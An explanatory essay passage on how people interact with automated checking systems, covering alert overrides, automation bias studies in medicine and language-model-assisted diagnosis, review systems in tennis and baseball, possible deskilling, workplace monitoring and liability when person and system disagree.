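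A breakdown by person needs more caution. If auditors check 20 of a doctor's overrides and find four mistakes, the true error rate for that doctor's overrides could be from about 6% to 44%. Angelova and colleagues had around 600 cases per judge and still could not reliably rate most judges individually. Some people also get harder cases. These results are more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for ranking staff.

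Finally, the organisation should retire alerts that people almost always refuse and are right to refuse. Masud and colleagues estimate that 52% to 70% of the allergy alerts at their hospital could potentially go, because the patient had already been given the drug. Someone should first check that the earlier dose caused no reaction. Prescribers in the outpatient study also overrode most kidney alerts (78%), but retiring those alerts would be a mistake, since most of the overrides were wrong. They need a clearer message or a more suitable moment. (Some of the Mayo Clinic's alerts exist to meet regulations, so the clinic cannot simply drop them.)

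Often a narrower rule is enough. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner, and the software raised false alarms partly because it searched too long a period for overlapping prescriptions. Shortening the period might remove many of those alerts while still warning about patients who would take both drugs at once. After such a change, the old rule can run in shadow mode for a few months so that auditors can check a sample of the alerts that prescribers no longer see.

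## Testing for automation bias

An audit of overrides covers only the decisions that triggered an alert. In the 10,000-decision example, the system raises no alert on 8,650 decisions, and 100 of those are errors. If people start to treat the lack of an alert as approval, they may check their own work less and make more errors, and the alert log will not show it.

Researchers call the two forms of automation bias commission errors (acting on a wrong alert) and omission errors (missing a problem because no alert came). Omission errors matter most when a machine is the overseer, because most of the time it raises no alert. They also undermine the earlier calculation, which assumed that people make as many errors with a check as without one. With the careful reviewer in that example, the person's own errors would have to rise from 500 to about 1,050 before the check did more harm than good. An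 organisation can therefore tolerate some loss of care, but it needs to know how much there is.

Many experiments measure only commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, could not measure omission errors because participants always saw advice before they could correct anything.

### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

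| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm if the correct suggestions helped. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

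Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

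Physicians who received altered advice in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice (an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points). If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. Making the advice optional gave little protection, since about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

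The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

In most overseeing systems, the person decides before the system flags a possible error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

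Wrong advice accounted for 17 of the 23. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but physicians could make this mistake only in the 48 where they were right and the model was wrong, and they followed the wrong advice in 35% of those. The choice of denominator alone can make published rates of automation bias look very different.

When physicians thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. But the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously.

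### When no alert comes

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both forms of error in an alert system. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each case contained one serious prescribing error. The system was off in a third of the cases, flagged the error in another third, and missed the error but flagged a safe medicine in the rest.

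| | System off | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors that students missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicines that students dropped | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they had a drug reference to check them against. Even so, they missed far more errors with a faulty system than with no system. Some of that increase may come from distraction, because whenever the system missed the real error, it also raised a false alarm about something else. A system that missed the error without raising a false alarm might do less harm.

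Other evidence on how people respond when software fails to flag something is mixed. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors used AI to review video from cameras that patients had swallowed, and they recorded no lesion that the software had not flagged. But they missed only 18 of 1,550 lesions with the software, compared with 211 without it. Any unflagged lesions must have been among those 18, so the doctors had very few to find on their own.

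Radiologists in another study often noticed fractures that the software had missed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested the software on children with brittle bones. When at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with it, they were right in 76 of 86 cases, including 52 where it had missed a fracture. These figures leave out any fractures that both the software and most of the radiologists missed.

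### Trusting the system too little

People can also dismiss a machine's correct warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied four radiologists acting as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers could see the first reader's marks. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI system or another radiologist, and whether to reveal which it was.

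Second readers corrected an AI first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew it was an AI and in 13.6% when they did not. Adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one.

The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign lumps. The comparison between second readers who were told the label and those who weren't is better evidence that the label itself matters, because they were randomly assigned. The researchers had also given the second readers a summary of the AI's typical mistakes, which may have helped them use the label well.

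Despite this extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human had marked. In six of those 13 cases, they did not know whether the first reading came from the AI or a human, so distrust of the AI label can't explain all of them.

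Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false flags but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. People may find it easier to reject a visible mark than to notice a missing one, though the missed cancers were probably also hard to see.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave clinicians the same wrong advice and varied only whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. The clinicians' accuracy did not differ between the two.

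People who trust a good system too little can lose most of its benefit. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software that looks for a dangerous bowel blockage on children's X-rays. Alone, the software found 81.7% of cases. Three radiologists found 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. But with the software, they correctly cleared 93% of children without the blockage, up from 77.1%. They seem to have accepted the software's negative results more readily than its positive ones, which is worrying if such systems are meant to oversee human decisions.

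Physicians have also gained little from using a language model that outperformed them at diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

### Laboratory findings and live work

All the experiments above used past or invented cases, so no patient depended on the answer. The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every woman's mammograms. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman.

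| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI system | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |

Flags from the AI alone led to a third as many recalls but twice as many cancer diagnoses. This suggests that the radiologists gave the software's flags too little weight. It does not show how many cancers they missed, because they presumably recalled the most suspicious of the AI's cases, and cancer would have been less common among the other 1,800. Later cancer diagnoses in those women would show how many were missed.

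In the German study described earlier, radiologists who could see the software's "normal" tags found fewer cancers among the tagged scans, which hints at the opposite problem in live screening.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias because participants have little reason to check the AI's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

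But laboratory studies may also understate the bias. In several of them, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, which gives attentive people good reason to be suspicious. Lyell and colleagues point out that people rely more on highly accurate automation, so a system that rarely fails in live work could leave them less ready when it does.

### Who is most affected

Inexperienced people are usually the most easily misled, but studies disagree on how well experience protects against this. Very experienced radiologists did badly with wrong suggestions in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings had no such effect on very experienced readers, who rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable both with and without the AI. Among inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 to 7 with the AI. This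 study had only nine readers.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. They report that experts abandoned right judgments after wrong advice at a rate of 7%, although some of these changes could be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. Time limits did not make such reversals more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Earlier studies cited in the paper have produced conflicting results on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure.

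Interruptions and longer cases made no difference to automation bias among the medical students. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work.

In the pathology study, experts who were confident in their unaided judgments relied on the AI less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainee radiologists changed only their confidence after seeing AI output, the main reason was trust in the AI. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it.

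### Which remedies work

According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested in 2023 that automation bias could be reduced by showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable. Trials of these and other remedies have had mixed results.

**Recording one's own judgment first** reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It also makes people look at the case before they can take the system's silence as reassurance. The remedy is only partial, because physicians in the dermatology study had recorded their answers and still followed 35% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer. Recording a judgment first need not reduce accuracy much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both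 as a first opinion and as a second one.

Some of the best recent evidence is for showing users how uncertain an AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the output of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

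The rating both displayed uncertainty and gave a second opinion, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes that language models tend to share.

An AI's explanations can help or harm the decisions people make with it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 101 radiologists no AI help, a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. But when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning still followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

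Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because that version of the model was right more often. In cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Reasoning also failed to reduce the influence of misleading answers in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. *Trusting the Tool* plausibly suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone.

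**Training and planted errors.** Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped a little. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success, including training people about it, prompting them to verify and letting them experience the automation's failures. Planted errors are therefore better supported as a way to measure automation bias than as a way to reduce it.

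The evidence on accountability conflicts. Lyell and colleagues cite a study of it among the unsuccessful attempts to reduce automation bias, but the *International AI Safety Report* lists it among the factors that seem to affect the bias's strength.

None of the trials above varied how often alerts appeared. Removing false alarms gives people fewer wrong alerts to follow and may stop them from ignoring the system. But people may also be more reassured when the system stays silent, so an organisation that cuts alerts should test, before and after, how often they miss problems the system did not flag.

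### A test an organisation can run

The prescribing experiment is a good template. The organisation makes a copy of its working software, cut off from real decisions, and loads past cases whose right answers are beyond reasonable dispute. It then plants errors in some of the cases and controls what the system does. Staff should know that the system can be wrong, as they would at work, but not which cases contain planted errors.

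| Case | System's response | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | Off | Errors missed |
| Contains an error | Correct alert | Errors missed despite the alert |
| Contains an error | Silent | Errors missed |
| Contains no error | Off | Correct decisions changed |
| Contains no error | False alarm | Correct decisions changed |

The test also needs ordinary cases with no error and no alert. Each person should see each case only once, in a randomly assigned version. The cases with the system off are essential because they show how often people make the same mistakes unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes some people would have made anyway.

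The organisation should report two results:

effect of silence = share of errors missed when silent − share missed when off

effect of false alarms = share of correct decisions changed after a false alarm − share changed when off

These two results were 28.7 and 56.9 percentage points for the medical students. A single combined score would hide the difference between them, and they have different remedies. Test results should also include the share of errors that people miss despite a correct alert, because a remedy that makes staff distrust everything would improve the first two results but worsen this one.

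The results can also show whether the system reduces missed errors overall. If s is its sensitivity in live use, then:

share of errors missed = s × share missed after a correct alert + (1 − s) × share missed when silent

Based on the students' figures, they would miss about 22% of errors with a system whose sensitivity was 80%, compared with 49% with no system. At a sensitivity of 25% they would miss about 60%, so the system would do harm. The break-even sensitivity is about 41%. These estimates assume that people behave the same way whatever the system's sensitivity, so the test should include correct and missed alerts in roughly their real proportions.

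If 30 people each see ten errors with the system on but silent and ten with it off, the estimated effect of silence will be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be alike. A test of this size can detect an effect as large as the students', but it can't reliably compare junior and senior staff.

Planted errors should be rare, since a high share of problem cases may change how people judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this concern about mammograms. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, each person needs to review 600 cases to see 30 errors, which staff could do over several weeks. An organisation that can't spare the time can plant errors in a larger share of cases, but should then trust the differences between conditions more than the rates themselves.

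## How people change when they know they will be checked

Someone who expects a machine to check their decisions may take more care, take less care, or start to favour whichever mistake causes less trouble. The clearest evidence comes from professional tennis, where cameras tracked the ball's landing point both before and after players gained the right to challenge officials' calls.

### Close calls in tennis

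Almog and colleagues studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, including 109 at tournaments where players could not yet challenge calls. Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces at those tournaments, so the researchers could use the same measurements to identify wrong calls before and after challenges were introduced. They had no list of the officials' original calls, so they inferred them from how each point continued. For example, if a player's shot landed out but that player won the point, the officials must have called it in. The researchers used challenge records to identify the calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

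Without review, officials called "in" for about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line (a tennis ball is 67 mm across). With review, this error was 8.6 percentage points more common, after adjusting for factors such as ball speed and score. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, mistaken "out" calls became 4.1 points less common. Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall could be due to chance, but the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line probably isn't (p = 0.034).

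Officials had become more likely to call a close ball in, probably because reversing an "in" call normally settles the point. After an "out" call is reversed, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, and the players may dispute that decision too. Players got 34% of mistaken "in" calls reversed but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials were not simply avoiding the mistakes most likely to be exposed.

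After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials' close calls later in the match also shifted away from that kind of mistake. The shift was larger when the mistake had been an "out" call. Formal penalties can't explain much of this, because officials' performance reviews didn't use Hawk-Eye data for the first couple of years.

People may become careless if they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. Almog and colleagues found no sign of this overall. For calls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

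The tournaments with review were not chosen at random, nearly all the matches without it came first, and the data do not identify individual officials. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the gap between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and could have been due to chance. A leading official of the time told them that training, staffing and instructions had not changed substantially, which makes other explanations less likely. Hawk-Eye is also almost perfect at this task, and people may respond differently to a system whose corrections they can reasonably dispute.

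### What the change in behaviour is worth

A buyer would normally estimate a checking system's value by applying its correction rate to the errors people make now. Almog and colleagues compare that estimate with what happened. The table shows errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Type of error | Without review | Forecast with review, if officials do not change | Actual result with review |
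|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" | 8.28 | 6.49 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

The forecast was for about 3.7 fewer errors, and the actual fall was about 4.9. If both types of error are equally harmful and correcting them has no downside, the benefit of review is about 32% larger than forecast.

The forecast overstates the value of review, however, if an uncorrected "in" error costs more than about four times as much as an "out" error. Officials left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls uncorrected than forecast, and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls (1.57 / 0.39 is about four). Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week at the time. If an "in" error costs ten times as much as an "out" error, each "out" error would have to cost $435 for review to cover that charge, compared with $386 in the forecast.

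Corrections can also have serious drawbacks. If the drawbacks of correcting a mistake are as great as those of leaving it alone, correcting it gains nothing, and review is worthwhile only if it leads people to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

The 32% is an illustration, because it uses unadjusted figures and part of it comes from an improvement in officials' accuracy that could be due to chance. The method is more useful than the number. An organisation should count each type of error again after the system goes live, before any corrections, and weight the errors by the harm they do.

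The tennis result also suggests looking at how awkward it is to correct each kind of mistake. Suppose a benefits office lets staff reverse a mistaken approval with one click but requires a form and a meeting to reverse a mistaken refusal. Staff may gradually approve more doubtful claims, even if the software checks both kinds of decision equally well.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a camera system settles it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

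The Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) counts 10,557 challenges over the season, of which 5,686 succeeded. Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players challenge only calls they think are mistaken, so the 54% overturn rate does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), on the league's website, treats a rate near 50% as a compliment to the umpires, because players choose which pitches to challenge and still lose about half the time.

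In an earlier trial, players challenged 2% to 3% of calls and corrected only about a fifth of all wrong calls, according to *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025). A change in how umpires call the pitches that no one challenges could therefore matter more than the corrections.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, looked for such a change in 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They measured separately where umpires place the edge of the zone and how sharply umpires distinguish pitches on either side of it. In 2026 the edge moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted, while sharpness stayed on its existing trend.

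As in tennis, the two kinds of error changed differently. Among four-seam fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of those outside the automated zone, compared with 41.9% in earlier seasons. The rate of mistaken ball calls stayed about the same, at around 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of mistaken strike calls halved, but the rate of mistaken ball calls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

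It is hard to say how much of this came from the prospect of a challenge. The league changed the official strike zone in the same season, so umpires may have been applying the new definition, and many of the earlier calls counted as errors may have been correct under the rules at the time. Every umpire also became subject to challenges at once, which leaves no comparison group.

The new definition has less effect on the response to individual reversals. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls the system had upheld. Changing a strike to a ball seemed to shrink the zone, but this could be chance. Lee and colleagues detected neither effect at the start of the umpire's next game, though a small one might have remained.

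Players also adapted. Houston's manager told the Associated Press that batters had become more selective about when to swing. About a month into the season, batters were earning walks, which take four balls, in 9.9% of their turns, the highest rate since 1950, according to Deseret News (2026). The smaller strike zone probably explains much of the high walk rate. An organisation that checks one group should expect others to change their behaviour too.

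### When the machine makes every call

South Korea's professional league automated all ball and strike calls in 2024. Popular Science reports that a human umpire still stands behind the plate, receives the system's data and announces the call. *Batter Up, Bias Down* (University of Michigan, 2026) describes a study that found automation reduced favouritism towards star hitters.

The American challenge system may have achieved some of the same benefit while leaving the first call to a person. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections tended to get a smaller strike zone than other batters. Lee and colleagues found that this gap narrowed in 2026. But even when their calls could be challenged, umpires still called a wider zone when the count favoured the batter and a tighter one when it favoured the pitcher.

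The league considered more than accuracy when it chose challenges over full automation. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that in the league's 2024 survey, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges to full automation.

Replacing an official with a machine removes the human bias, but someone then has to watch the machine. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. During one match on Centre Court, operators mistakenly switched off part of the system for a game, and the All England Club, which runs the tournament, said the chair umpire did not know. When a ball landed out on a line that a line judge would have been responsible for watching, no call came, and the umpire stopped play and had the point replayed.

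### Do people lose skill?

A system can also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The software helps during the search rather than checking a finished decision, so these studies are only indirect evidence about oversight.

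*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, covers colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for other patients, the rate was 22.4% of 648 procedures. A fall that large would be unlikely by chance, but seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it.

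A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
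| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, they did about as well as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This comparison adjusts for differences between the doctors in the group but not for the patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage. Individually, six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks more like ordinary variation than a general loss or gain of skill.

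The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when it fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more could miss a decline in finding smaller ones.

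Other studies are more encouraging, but none settles the question. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, while those who had been poor at it did not change significantly. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone, which could hide a loss caused by AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study had only six doctors.

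### What may separate learning from loss

Clinicians using the AI tool at Penda Health in Kenya came to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, at least according to the software's ratings. If part of that improvement was real, they learned from the tool, unlike the Polish doctors, who may have lost skill by using AI.

One plausible reason is the timing of the software's input. The Kenyan clinicians have to write down a diagnosis before they see the software's feedback, so they still practise diagnosing. The colonoscopy software marks spots while doctors are searching, so they may come to search less. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

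The kind of feedback probably matters too. Penda's software gives a reason and suggests an action, and many of its lessons, such as recording vital signs, are easy to reuse. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look but doesn't explain how to spot other polyps. The doctor also gets no feedback on polyps that both the doctor and the software missed.

Evidence from baseball suggests that public correction alone does not build a lasting skill. An umpire has only about two calls overturned per game, and the adjustments that follow seem to disappear by the next game. A few corrections may lead an umpire to move the edge of the strike zone without helping him see it better. Penda also coached its clinicians, so the software may not account for everything they learned.

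No study has varied these features one at a time, so an organisation should measure unaided skill itself. It can record performance before the system goes live and compare it with performance in randomly chosen weeks when the system is in shadow mode. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28% to 22%, would take about 800 unaided cases in each period. Staff should keep using the system between those weeks, because a long break would test whether skill recovers instead of whether it has declined.

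### The costs of being watched

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found little evidence that people work better when they are monitored. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring increased stress whatever form it took. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is effectively zero. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules.

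A correlation of 0.11 is small, since it accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. But a few people may still find monitoring very hard to bear. Much of this research concerns systems that record or count people's work without correcting it, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that a correct alert can prevent a mistake. It does mean that an organisation should not assume staff will perform better merely because a system monitors them.

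Ravid and colleagues also found that workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more open and less invasive. Keeping the criteria secret is unlikely to prevent gaming anyway. Lee and colleagues cite research on an online platform that rated workers with an algorithm whose workings were hidden from them. Some workers experimented to find out what raised their scores, and others cut back their activity on the platform. Drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel just often enough to stop a warning had similarly worked out how to satisfy a rule, though theirs was easy to discover.

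People may also respond differently when a machine judges them. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which workers changed the quantity and quality of their output when an AI evaluated it, and in which job seekers applied differently when they expected an AI to assess them. The tennis study can't separate a reaction to the machine from a reaction to review in general, because no tournament had human reviewers as fast and accurate as Hawk-Eye.

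Almog and colleagues note that the workers who most dislike being corrected in public may be the most likely to leave, so a study of the remaining staff would understate how strongly the original workforce reacted. The pool of tennis officials stayed stable, but that may not be true elsewhere. A hospital or bank should therefore track resignations and transfer requests alongside error rates, and compare them with those of teams that do not yet have the system.

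## Who is accountable when person and system disagree

Suppose a hospital's software flags a doctor's decision, the doctor keeps or changes it, and the patient is harmed. In a negligence case, the court would judge the doctor much as it would without the software, by asking whether a reasonably careful colleague would have done the same with the same information, which now includes the alert. The people who made the software, bought it and chose how readily it raises an alert also affected the outcome.

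### The four cases

A doctor who follows a correct alert usually fixes the mistake before it causes harm, so nobody is to blame. But if the alert comes too late, for example after the patient has taken the first dose, the doctor may be liable for the original mistake and the hospital for not running the check sooner. The log also records the mistake, and an employer could use that record to discipline the doctor.

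A doctor with the final say normally remains responsible when a wrong alert leads them to replace a sound decision with a harmful one, but can argue that careful colleagues would also have trusted a system the hospital had approved. The hospital may share the blame if it never tested the software on its own patients, and so may the maker if the software was defective. If the software blocked the original decision and the doctor could not override it, most of the blame should go to whoever gave the software that power.

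A doctor who rightly overrides a wrong alert can still get into trouble if the patient does badly, because the log will show a dismissed warning. Employers can also discourage correct overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted job seekers into three categories. Staff could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

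The doctor who overrides a correct alert is the most exposed to blame, because the log records the warning. But if that type of alert is wrong 95 times in 100, a careful doctor has little reason to change a decision when it appears. Some of the blame then belongs to whoever set the alert threshold, which may be a hospital committee or a manufacturer whose default nobody reviewed.

Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, whichever of these cases applies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that did not involve AI. The jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer above the 60% threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages.

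Makers have been harder to hold liable. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to blame the developers of healthcare AI. Holding makers liable should become easier in the EU, where new product liability rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

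### What mock jurors make of an alert

Researchers have tested how a logged alert affects blame by asking members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people judged two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had analysed the same scan. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for that case:

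| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for overriding an AI alert and, if anything, more leniently when the AI had also missed the bleed.

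Hindsight probably explains part of this. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An alert makes this harder because the system had found the abnormality at the time. Jurors also see only the alert that turned out to be right, not the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed that month. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that people have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI when they know that the AI makes errors.

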